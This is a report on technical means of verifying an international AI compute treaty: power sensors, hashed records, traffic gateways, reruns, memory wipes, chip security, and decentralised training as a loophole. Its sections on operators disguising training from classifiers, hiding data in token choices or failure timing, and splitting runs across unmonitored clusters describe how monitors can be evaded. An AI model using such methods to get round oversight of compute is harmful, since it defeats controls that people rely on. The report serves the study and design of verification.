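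One remedy is to combine evidence over time. For each five-minute window, Kimpson and colleagues calculate *p*, the share of compliant windows that would score at least as high, and convert it to 1/(2√*p*). A window with a *p* of 1 per cent counts as 5, and one with a *p* of 25 per cent counts as 1. The test multiplies these numbers together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000, so five windows in a row at 1 per cent are enough. It is designed to raise a false alarm at no more than one compliant facility in 1,000, however long the test runs, and it raised three in 2,000 simulated days. This guarantee assumes that false alarms occur independently, but a harmless machine with a regular cycle would make a facility's windows all score high together.

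A verifier can also combine evidence across chips, because a large training run uses many of them. In a hypothetical example, inspectors check 100 randomly chosen chips with a test that detects 96 per cent of training and has a 1 per cent false alarm rate. They investigate only if the test flags six or more chips. The chance of an investigation is about 0.05 per cent if the facility is compliant and about 96 per cent if a tenth of its chips are training a forbidden model. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but chips that serve the same unusual product would probably trigger false alarms together.

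Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards. Inspectors must investigate an anomaly, but it does not prove a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a legitimate reason to change its work.

### Workloads the classifier has never seen

Companies will always run some work that was not among the examples a classifier learned from. New hardware seems to be a smaller difficulty than new software. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was more than 99 per cent accurate on undisguised work. Kimpson took two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp and tested them on the new recordings, which came from the same type of chip. One classified all the prefill as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4 per cent of the time, but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

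Some harmless work resembles training. A facility that processes a large batch of documents overnight may repeat the same computation at regular intervals, and the power controls on some chips create cycles of their own. Inspectors could record these patterns in advance for each facility, although an operator who knew the list might use it to disguise training.

Kimpson's approach flags anything unlike the declared work, so inspectors don't have to anticipate every kind of forbidden work. But the operator has to declare everything. When prefill was missing from the reference recordings, the program flagged all of it. It was also in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. With a short reference recorded on one day, the program flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days, so inspectors would need recordings from several days. A company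 that changes its products every week would need new recordings constantly. The study tested only one small model.

Training and inference are becoming less distinct, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that their physical signatures may become harder to separate as a result. Reinforcement learning, for example, already includes much inference. The training examples in the four studies were mainly pre-training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), so they provide little evidence on whether a sensor could recognise reinforcement learning.

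### Operators who try to mislead the sensor

An operator can interfere with the measurements. Telemetry is the most exposed because the operator's own software reads the sensors and could report false values. The telemetry results hold only if the chip protects its readings, signs them and prevents anyone from replacing the monitoring program. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that these protections do not yet exist. An external meter belongs to the verifier and is harder to falsify, but inspectors must install and guard it. Putting a probe on every chip would require access to every server, while measuring a facility's incoming power supply takes only a few meters.

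The reference recordings from which a monitor learns what is normal need the same protection. Kimpson found that a monitor with a bad reference can miss hidden training and raise no alarms at all. Inspectors should therefore be present when the recordings are made. They should also periodically test the monitor by running training themselves, including kinds that closely resemble the permitted work.

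An operator can also disguise the training. All four studies tried this, and most disguises failed. Detection depended heavily on whether the classifier had seen the disguise before. Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds. Their classifier detected a disguise every time after training on examples of it. It detected 92 per cent on average against families it had not seen, but only 43 to 87 per cent when the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of their four unseen disguises and 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. An extra rule aimed at the weight update raised detection under the fourth to at least 98 per cent, but they devised the rule after seeing the disguise.

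These results create a difficulty for a treaty between rivals, because a verifier would like to keep its classifier secret, but a government that might face an accusation will want to know how the test works. Kimpson and colleagues more cautiously assumed that the operator knows the detector and its threshold. The best disguise they found hid 73 per cent of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the combined test still caught 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, though some of the rest would probably have escaped however long the test ran.

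Disguising a training run also makes it less efficient. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp measured slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, and the most effective one in the facility study needed about 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result, at least for a very small model. The extra time matters for a frontier run, which would take almost six months instead of three on 20,000 H100s. It matters much less at the draft agreement's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, where a run on 10,000 H100s would take six days instead of three.

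### What energy shows about the amount of computing

Recognising training does not tell the verifier how large the training run is, which is what a cap on compute limits. Total energy seems a natural measure, because every operation uses some. The basic relation is

*E* = *rC* + *E*₀,

where *E* is the energy on the meter, *r* the energy per operation, *C* the number of operations and *E*₀ the energy for everything else, such as cooling. The verifier knows only *E*. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured values of *r* from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the number format. The same energy could therefore pay for very different amounts of computing.

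They calculated the most hidden work that a perfect meter could fail to rule out. Even when the verifier knew the number format of the declared work, this was 116 per cent of what the chip could do in that format running at full speed the whole time. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because chips compute faster in some formats. It is a cautious upper bound, but a schedule they constructed did hide at least 41 per cent.

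With several further restrictions, including letting the verifier rerun the declared work under known conditions, the bound fell sharply to 5.9 per cent. But 5.9 per cent of the peak capacity of 100,000 H100s is still enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two days.

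## Checking declared work through records, network taps and repeated computation

A power meter may show that chips are training a model, but not which model or how many operations have gone into it. A verifier can check more directly by repeating part of a company's recorded work and comparing the results. However, the records contain model weights, trade secrets and customers' messages, which no company would hand to a foreign government. In most designs, the company therefore commits to its records straight away and later opens a small random sample for checking, in a place where the verifier learns only whether each record passed.

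### Committing to a record without revealing it

The commitment relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data, or find two sets of data with the same hash. With simpler checksums, it is feasible to find two sets of data that match. *Network Traffic Hashing*, a set of tests by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, gives the example of a forger who changes a payment record from 1,000 to 9,000 and restores the original checksum by also changing six characters of padding.

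Suppose a company runs a chatbot. For each batch of requests, it saves a record of the inputs, outputs, settings and model identity, and sends the verifier only a hash of that record. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the company must load the matching records into a sealed facility. A computer there hashes each record again, which would reveal any change since the company sent the original hash. It then reruns the work to see whether the recorded model produces those outputs from those inputs. The company sent the hashes before it knew which ones the verifier would pick, so it could not falsify only the records that would go unchecked.

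As in the earlier example of 10,000 computing jobs, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation if 1 per cent of the records are false. More generally, if a share *f* of the records is false, *n* checks have a 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of finding at least one false record. This chance hardly depends on the total number of records, so sampling suits data centres that handle billions of requests.

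A data centre with 100,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year at 40 per cent utilisation. A hidden run at the draft agreement's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would use 0.08 per cent of that. If the company passed the run off as ordinary work, and each record covered one chip-hour, inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it by checking about 3,800 randomly chosen records a year. One server with eight chips could rerun that sample in under three weeks.

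A company whose records are true but incomplete is harder to catch. Suppose its records show an hour of inference that its chips can finish in 54 minutes. Every rerun would match the records, yet a tenth of the chips' time would be free for other work. With that tenth, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. The verifier therefore also has to know how fast the declared work should run, to tell whether it fills the available time. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

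### From training transcripts to records of inference

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme of this kind for training in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind). Chips would occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in their memory. For each training run, the developer would keep a transcript containing the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. An inspector who found a snapshot on a chip could demand the transcript that explained it, then repeat a few short stretches of training. If the transcript was honest, training from one saved copy should produce weights very close to those in the next.

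A cheater might invent a transcript that passes these spot checks. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop tests to detect code and data made for that purpose. Shavit's scheme also depends on the chips logging their weights accurately, and much of the later work is on collecting the evidence outside the chip instead.

Recent designs also tend to start with inference, because it breaks up into small, separate jobs. A million tokens of text take up a few megabytes, and anyone with the model can reproduce the answer from them. Training on a trillion tokens takes a million times as much input, and reproducing even a single step requires the current state of the whole model, which is over 10 terabytes for the largest models. One proposal would therefore require every output to be reproducible from an approved model, a small input and a small amount of computing, so the verifier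 would not need to read the company's code.

The main methods differ in what each side has to trust.

| Method | What it can show | What both sides must trust | What could leak | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway device | All traffic in and out belongs to declared jobs | Optical parts and guards at the site | Data hidden in the model's answers | Design and simulation |
| Jointly trusted data centre | The recorded model and inputs give the recorded outputs | The building, and some way of checking the computers in it | Company secrets, to either side's spies | Proposal |
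| Bandwidth limit | Racks of chips cannot exchange what ordinary training requires | Cables and network equipment | Almost nothing | Existing equipment, little tested against cheating |
| Security features in chips | Which software and model a chip loaded | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Little, unless someone extracts the keys | On sale, but not secure against a hostile state |

### A gateway that fingerprints all traffic

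A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Taps on the links between chips would capture the computation in progress, though Baker and colleagues think the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) start with a data centre's links to the outside world. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, they design a gateway that all of the data centre's traffic must pass through, so that the results of hidden work cannot leave unnoticed.

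An operator can hide a message in details of the traffic that the record leaves out, so hashing alone would not be enough. For example, an operator making 1,000 connections a second could send about 10 megabytes (MB) a day by choosing between two port numbers (the labels that keep connections apart) for each one. The gateway replaces such details with random numbers. It then holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes any message in their timing. It also hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes.

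Either side could hide messages in the random numbers if it chose them alone, so each side's machine commits to a number before it receives the other's, and the gateway combines the two. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, give the company a copy of everything the verifier receives and let the verifier watch the company's part of the equipment. Both sides therefore have to trust the splitters and some other simple optical parts, but they never have to trust the same processor.

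Some information would still get out. An operator could pretend that its hardware had failed and encode a message in the point at which each answer breaks off. At the normal rate of about 96 failures a day for 200,000 chips, this would carry about 1,000 bits a day. Sending out a 1 TB model this way would take about 20 million years, but 1,000 bits is enough for a sentence describing a research result. The gateway therefore protects much better against moving a secretly trained model than against secret research. It also doesn't stop the owner from using a hidden model inside the building or sending data over a cable or radio link that inspectors have missed.

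There is a lot of data, but storing it is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 chips of the H100's generation, producing 200 million tokens a second, would send about 1.26 million TB of messages a year. The hard drives to store all of it would cost the company about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. Most of that data is packaging around single tokens, so better formatting would greatly reduce the storage cost.

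Short messages also make the hashes less effective at hiding content. If each hash covers one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier can hash every possible token and look up the match. Putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many messages together prevents this. But if a single hash covered a month of traffic, the company would have to rerun the whole month.

### Why reruns do not match exactly

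Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, and then adds 100, it gets 101. AI chips group their sums differently depending on the software and on how many customers' requests they are processing together. When two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may be completely different.

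Language models also choose tokens partly at random. To make a rerun possible, the company records the seed, the number its software used to generate the random choices. The checking computer goes through the recorded answer instead of writing its own, and tests whether a machine doing the declared work with that seed could plausibly have produced each token.

The verifier must then decide how large a deviation to accept. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a 2025 method by Rinberg and others sorts tokens into three tiers by their likelihood under the recorded seed and their rank among the model's candidates. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, a cheat could hide less than 0.5 per cent of the information that a freely chosen token can carry. A free choice among about 152,000 tokens carries 17 bits, so the cheat could hide at most about 0.1 bits per token.

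Even a leak of 0.1 bits per token is too much for a large data centre. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the leak adds up to 40 million bits a second, and a cheat could smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. This assumes that the chips are fully busy and that the cheat controls every answer. At a tenth of that rate it would take about three weeks, which is still fast enough to matter. This is by far the largest known leak in the gateway design.

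The best remedy is to eliminate the deviations. Inference can already give bit-for-bit identical results if the type of chip, the software and the grouping of requests are the same, so the company would have to record all of those conditions. DeepSeek has published software that achieves this for a leading model, reportedly with little loss of speed. Because an exact rerun needs the same type of chip, Chinese inspectors of an American data centre would have to use chips supplied by the party they were checking, or software that imitates those chips.

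### Where the reruns would take place

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a jointly trusted data centre where rival states could check each other's records. It could be small, because it would rerun only a sample of the declared work. But it would hold company secrets and customers' messages, and a very slow outgoing link would protect only some of them. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out a 1 TB model would take 250 years, but a description of a valuable algorithm could be sent within a minute.

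Building computers that both governments trust may be the hardest part. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya (2026) advises researchers to stop trying to build them. Nuclear arms control experts spent three decades working on electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An attacker can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. This adds no parts and is almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

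Cankaya would put the checking facility inside the inspected party's data centre, so confidential data never leaves. Each side would bring processors it trusts, and these would check one another's results. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray flipping a bit, so the parties would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate and how many faults to tolerate.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the facility unnecessary. Such a proof shows that a given model produced a given output and reveals nothing else about the model. In small experiments, producing one took over a million times as long as the original computation, but the company would have to prove only the tokens that the verifier picked. If each proof took a million times as much compute as the original computation, and the company set aside 0.1 per cent of its compute for proofs, it could prove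 one token in a billion. At 200 million tokens a second, that is about 17,000 a day, and 3,200 checks are enough to catch a 0.1 per cent rate of falsification with 96 per cent probability. Each proof would take several orders of magnitude more compute if it had to cover every earlier token in a long conversation. Programming errors in some proof systems have also allowed people to prove false statements.

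### Limits on bandwidth and memory

A verifier could also make large training runs impractical instead of checking each job. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would do this by removing the fast network between racks of chips and capping the speed of the remaining links. These limits would hinder ordinary training, in which racks exchange adjustments to the whole model every few seconds, more than serving customers, which mostly involves sending text.

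One set of adjustments to a trillion-parameter model takes up 1 TB at one byte per parameter, so a rack capped at 10 MB a second would need 28 hours to send it. If the rack's 72 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, it could send its answers at 0.6 MB a second using four bytes per token. Today's streaming format uses 200 bytes per token, which would require 29 MB a second, so companies would have to change how they package text to stay under the cap. Video services would need far more bandwidth, and a treaty would have to exempt them or provide another way to check them.

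Developers can partly get round the limit by exchanging adjustments less often and compressing them. If each rack worked for five minutes and then sent 27 gigabytes (GB), each exchange would take about 45 minutes, and training would slow down about tenfold instead of several thousandfold. Published runs of this kind have used far fewer machines than a frontier data centre contains, so the real slowdown at that scale is unknown.

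Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap, because the model's attempts at tasks are ordinary text. A monitored data centre could generate these attempts, and a small hidden one could train on them and send back weight updates. A 1 GB update would arrive in under two minutes. So a cap on outgoing data alone would not be enough, and even a cap in both directions would have to be very tight.

Regular memory wipes would make these schemes harder, because each rack would lose any training progress made since the last wipe. To check that a wipe has happened, the verifier sends a starting number, which the operator's machines use to calculate enough random-looking data to fill their memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply, which is too short to recalculate the data. A machine that returns the right values has almost no room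 left for anything else. The operator has to wipe every device at once, because otherwise it could move data from one device to another.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping the memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes without the disks, and over 24 hours with 15 TB of disk storage. Both figures are projections from tests on smaller equipment. A daily 43-minute wipe would take up 3 per cent of a data centre's working time, which companies might accept, but they would have to keep the disks outside the racks. Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe network switches, which also have memory.

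### Security features in the chips

Some AI chips already have security features that a verifier could use. With secure boot, a chip starts only software that has an approved digital signature. Confidential computing hides a customer's data from the machine's owner and lets the chip sign a statement of which software and model it has loaded. A verifier could compare that statement with a list of approved models without seeing any weights.

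Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, because they observe the work directly. But these features were made for customers who trust the manufacturer. Under a treaty, China would have to trust Nvidia's chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. As with location checks, the owner might also extract the chip's secret key. States might have to replace insecure chips, and Cankaya points out that new AI hardware takes years to develop. Taps and gateways are attractive partly because inspectors could add them to chips that companies already own.

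### Prototypes, costs and timetables

The existing prototypes are small. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a pilot the firm is building on one rack of Nvidia H200s, with network taps and a method called DiFR for checking reruns that do not match exactly. In its hashing tests, an ordinary server kept up with a 400-gigabit-per-second link when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, but not when they were very short. The newest data-centre links are four times as fast, and putting a server on every link would take up a lot of space. The firm plans to try smaller, specialised devices.

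The tests also showed how many bits the hashes need. At the highest packet rate on such a link, two different packets would share a 64-bit hash by chance after about nine seconds, and a 128-bit hash after more than 1,000 years.

The two fastest functions in the tests use a secret key, which could be a problem under a treaty. The gateway design requires the company to confirm that the outgoing hashes contain no stolen data, and it cannot do this if only the verifier has the key. If the company has the key too, it may be able to forge matching records. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes.

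Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month trial in which independent experts will attack a complete verification system running on 16 H100s. The experts, at a government-funded research institute, will choose their own attacks and publish the results even if the system fails. The trial uses the chips' security features to check which model they have loaded, and aims to estimate how much computing they do to within 10 per cent from power readings. Lucid Computing, a start-up, says that this will not be good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites a progress review by Amodo Design, which found significant progress on the algorithms but rated the security of the servers that repeat computations, the installation of network taps and physical audits "not on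 track".

Published estimates of time and cost depend on how much they include. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, since the parts are relatively cheap. Cankaya wants a full system that companies could install within weeks or months for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent, but these are design goals. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives an estimate of one to two years for the monitoring technology in Plan A. The blog's author has recommended grants to organisations working on that technology.

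The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic, listing the split of compute between training and inference among the things states could verify now or in the near future. That may be right for a cooperative company. But Baker and colleagues expect that a state determined to cheat could circumvent both on-chip features and external devices until research has made substantial progress. Even on the one-to-two-year estimate, an agreement signed in early 2027 would have no finished system until 2028 or 2029, unless governments started funding the work before they signed.

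## Training spread across many small sites

Satellite searches and limits on cluster size are based on the assumption that a large training run needs a large site. Decentralised training, in which chips at several sites train one model over ordinary network links, weakens that assumption. Start-ups and volunteers have openly trained models this way, though with far less compute than the leading companies use.

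### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary training, many copies of the model learn in parallel, and after every batch the chips combine their weight changes so that the copies stay identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says that chips update one another several times a second.

The changes take up about as much space as the model itself. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that is 140 GB. A 400-gigabit-per-second link inside a data centre can send this in three seconds, but a 1-gigabit-per-second link takes about 19 minutes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years, because it needs about 235,000 exchanges and each would take eight days.

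### Synchronising less often

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site starts with the same weights θ and trains its own copy for a fixed number of steps, perhaps 100, without contacting the others. It then calculates how far its weights have moved. The sites average these movements,

Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (θ − θₘ),

where *M* is the number of sites and θₘ the new weights at site *m*. They use Δ to update the shared weights and start again. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send a 500th as much data. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments found only a small loss of quality at that interval.

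Later methods reduce the traffic further. Some send the model in pieces while the chips keep computing. Others send only the largest changes, heavily rounded, and save the rest for the next exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that compressed each exchange 146-fold this way. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also removes the need for sites to wait for one another. A central program merges the updates that have arrived and lets slower sites catch up later. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent breakdowns, dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised the share of chip time spent on useful work from 40 to 86 per cent.

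Synchronising less often lets the copies drift apart, and averaging them then loses some of what each has learned. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured the trade-off between chip use and model quality on a small model trained over slow links. Moving from an exchange every 100 steps to one every 1,000 raised the share of time the chips were busy from 36 to 85 per cent, but it also raised the model's perplexity from 18.7 to 28.2, which is much worse.

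Adding sites also lowers the quality of the trained model. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight lowers it as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a run in a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

### The largest runs so far

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 across several continents in late 2024. Covenant-72B followed in March 2026 and was the largest decentralised run up to then. In July, *Agora* (2026) reported on Pluralis-8B, which volunteers trained mostly on consumer graphics cards. For comparison, the table includes two conventional models, GPT-5 and one from the open project Marin. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, expected the Marin model to take about three months to train.

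| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Sites | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 14 | Chips busy 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 73 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Up to 20 at a time | Chips busy 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 330 contributors' machines | 63% of a data centre's |
| Marin (2026) | 535 billion, 23 billion in use | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP planned | Conventional | – |
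| GPT-5 (2025) | Secret | About 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Conventional | – |

GPT-5 took about 140 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4, took about 1,000 times as much compute as the biggest decentralised training runs.

Covenant-72B did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a conventional model from 2023. It scored 67.1 per cent against Llama's 65.6 on a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6 against 84.3 on a test of common sense. Meta used nearly twice as much text, but Covenant's text was newer and probably better, so the comparison does not show how much the slow links reduced quality. Other decentralised runs have gone badly. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research, trained on slightly more text than Covenant-72B but scored 24.2 per cent on the same knowledge test, where random guessing would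 score 25.

Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year at the frontier. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. But growth has recently been slower. Covenant-72B, trained about 15 months after INTELLECT-1, used eight times as much compute, so growth between the two was roughly fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier.

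Epoch AI doubts that volunteers will gather enough chips to catch up this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI chips for a frontier run, but Bitcoin pays its participants.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training, because the model's attempts at tasks are only text. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that adjusted the weights. A site that only generates attempts is doing inference, so a power test that looks for training would not flag it.

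### What this does to a limit on cluster size

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of 16 H100s performs about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. Five such clusters could therefore together reach the agreement's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, with each small enough to go unmonitored.

INTELLECT-1, a small real example, was trained at sites with eight H100s each, half the limit for an unmonitored cluster, but used six times the 10²² FLOP at which the draft requires approval. Covenant-72B used almost half the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but each of its sites had at least eight B200s, which is over the cluster limit. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a run near 10²⁴ FLOP on clusters that the draft would leave unmonitored.

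The next table shows how many clusters of 16 H100s it would take to match a conventional run within a year. The third column applies Epoch AI's estimate of the loss from adding sites.

| Conventional run to match | Clusters, if nothing were lost | Clusters, with the loss | H100s, with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 | 7 | 120 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 | 130 | 2,000 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 300 | 1,200 | 19,000 |

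The figures for hundreds of sites are speculative because they extend a trend measured on eight. They also don't account for memory limits. In the basic method, every site has to hold the whole model, and 16 H100s can train a model with at most about 91 billion parameters. A developer would need 110 trillion tokens of text to use 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a model that small, far more than anyone is known to have collected from the open web. Splitting a larger model between sites avoids this limit, but the sites then have to exchange intermediate results constantly, which reduces efficiency further.

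Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models these losses in more detail. Given up to two years, a developer using only clusters below the draft's limit could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP with less than $2 million of hardware. Exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP would take $31 million of hardware, and 10²⁶ FLOP $3.8 billion. These estimates rely on experiments with at most 16 copies of an AI model, so the highest figure is the least certain. Covenant-72B, which appeared after Rahman built the model of these losses, performed better than that model predicted.

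The loophole is therefore easiest to exploit for smaller training runs. Using more sites also increases the chance of discovery. Suppose that each site has a 1 per cent chance of exposure in a year, that these chances are independent and that one discovery reveals the whole network. Inspectors would then have a 7 per cent chance of finding a run on seven sites within a year, a 73 per cent chance with 130 sites and near certainty with 1,200. A strict cap is easier to break unnoticed than a loose one because a run can exceed it with fewer sites.

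### Volunteers, companies and states

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes communities that train models over the internet from large companies that link their own data centres. A treaty would also have to deal with a state that hides its sites. Each of these three cases leaves different evidence.

Volunteer projects are easy to find because they have to recruit strangers. Covenant-72B recorded its participants on a public blockchain, which shows that at least 70 contributed. Stopping a project could be harder, since its members may live in many countries and come and go. But most projects still have a central point. Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through one company's storage service, and a government could order that company to cut them off. Volunteer projects also train slowly. At Pluralis-8B's rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take more than four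 years, and a frontier run would take about 250 years.

A company with several declared sites leaves much more evidence, including buildings, power contracts, network links and staff. Companies have strong commercial reasons to train across sites, because getting several gigawatts of power in one place is difficult. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, quoted in *multicluster training*, calls the practice "inevitable". Epoch AI describes a feasible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

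Google has tested the method on a modest scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In separate tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1 per cent on benchmarks, against 64.4 for ordinary training. A simulation with eight data centres needed 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198. A cap on traffic between declared sites would therefore have to be very low to prevent such a run.

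The main risk with declared sites is that nobody adds up the compute they each contribute to a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a developer could divide a run between cloud providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up deposits. A treaty can address this by applying its cap to the total compute used to train a model across all sites, and requiring every site to record which model it worked on.

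A state with hidden sites is the hardest case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 100,000 H100s at 20 sites of 5,000 each, and argues that a state could easily tolerate a 30 per cent loss of efficiency. Epoch AI's trend implies that 20 sites would need about 80 per cent more compute. Even with that penalty, a frontier run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about a month instead of 17 days, a delay that would hardly deter a government.

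Each of the 20 sites would draw about 7 MW, and satellites have so far reliably detected only sites above about 10 MW. Network traffic would reveal little, because the sites would exchange little data and encrypt it, and the state may control the internet providers. The state would still have to obtain 100,000 chips and find people to install and maintain them, so purchases and staff are the best remaining signs.

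### Proposed answers

Rahman rates six countermeasures.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against a state | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Limit on memory per cluster | Medium | Medium | Low |
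| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These are one researcher's judgements, and none of the measures rates higher than medium against a state. Rahman recommends combining the last four. *The Closing Window* (2026) is a little more hopeful about internet providers. It suggests they could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but says competent adversaries might defeat this.

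One response is to lower the limit on cluster size. On the assumptions behind the table of clusters, cutting the limit from 16 H100s to 4 would raise the number of chips needed for a given run by only about 40 per cent. The run would also need more than five times as many sites, which would help inspectors and informants. But an ordinary server with eight chips would then need monitoring, so the rule would reach thousands more universities and small companies.

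A limit on memory would affect fewer bystanders. The draft counts only computing speed, and some chips have much more memory for their speed than an H100, so clusters of them can train bigger models while staying under the speed limit. Rahman would also require monitoring of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 GB). This would raise the cost of a hidden 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Ordinary workstations and single eight-chip H100 servers would stay well below the memory limit.

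Chip tracking could help detect decentralised training, because chips are the one thing that a decentralised run needs more of than a conventional run. But the 19,000 H100s in the table are only about 0.04 per cent of the world's stock, so only a register of individual serial numbers could reveal that they were missing. Many chips already sold cannot be fitted with location checks, and Google's experiments show that one run can mix old and new chips without losing quality, so these older chips will remain a weakness in any tracking scheme.

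Governments could also restrict research into decentralised training. The draft agreement covers research that endangers verification, and Scher gives decentralised training as an example. A ban would come late, since the basic methods are already public and Epoch AI's review covered more than 100 papers. It would also restrict useful work, because Google developed its version partly to keep training going when chips fail.

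Small experiments would be nearly impossible to police. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. But nobody has shown that distributed training methods work well across hundreds of small clusters, and testing this would require that many clusters. A ban on large trials could therefore leave anyone planning to cheat unsure whether a hidden training run would succeed.

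## Testing models and tracking releases

Tests measure what a model can do, including any gains from better algorithms or undeclared chips, which a verifier could miss by only counting chips and monitoring data centres. Test results could help the verifier find out whether frontier models are improving faster than the parties agreed, and whether a particular model is more capable than its declared training compute should allow.

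### How the Epoch Capabilities Index merges benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and the best models soon solve nearly all of each one. To follow progress for longer, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from school testing. If enough pupils sit two exams, examiners can tell from their results which exam is harder, and can then compare pupils who sat only one.

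The model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

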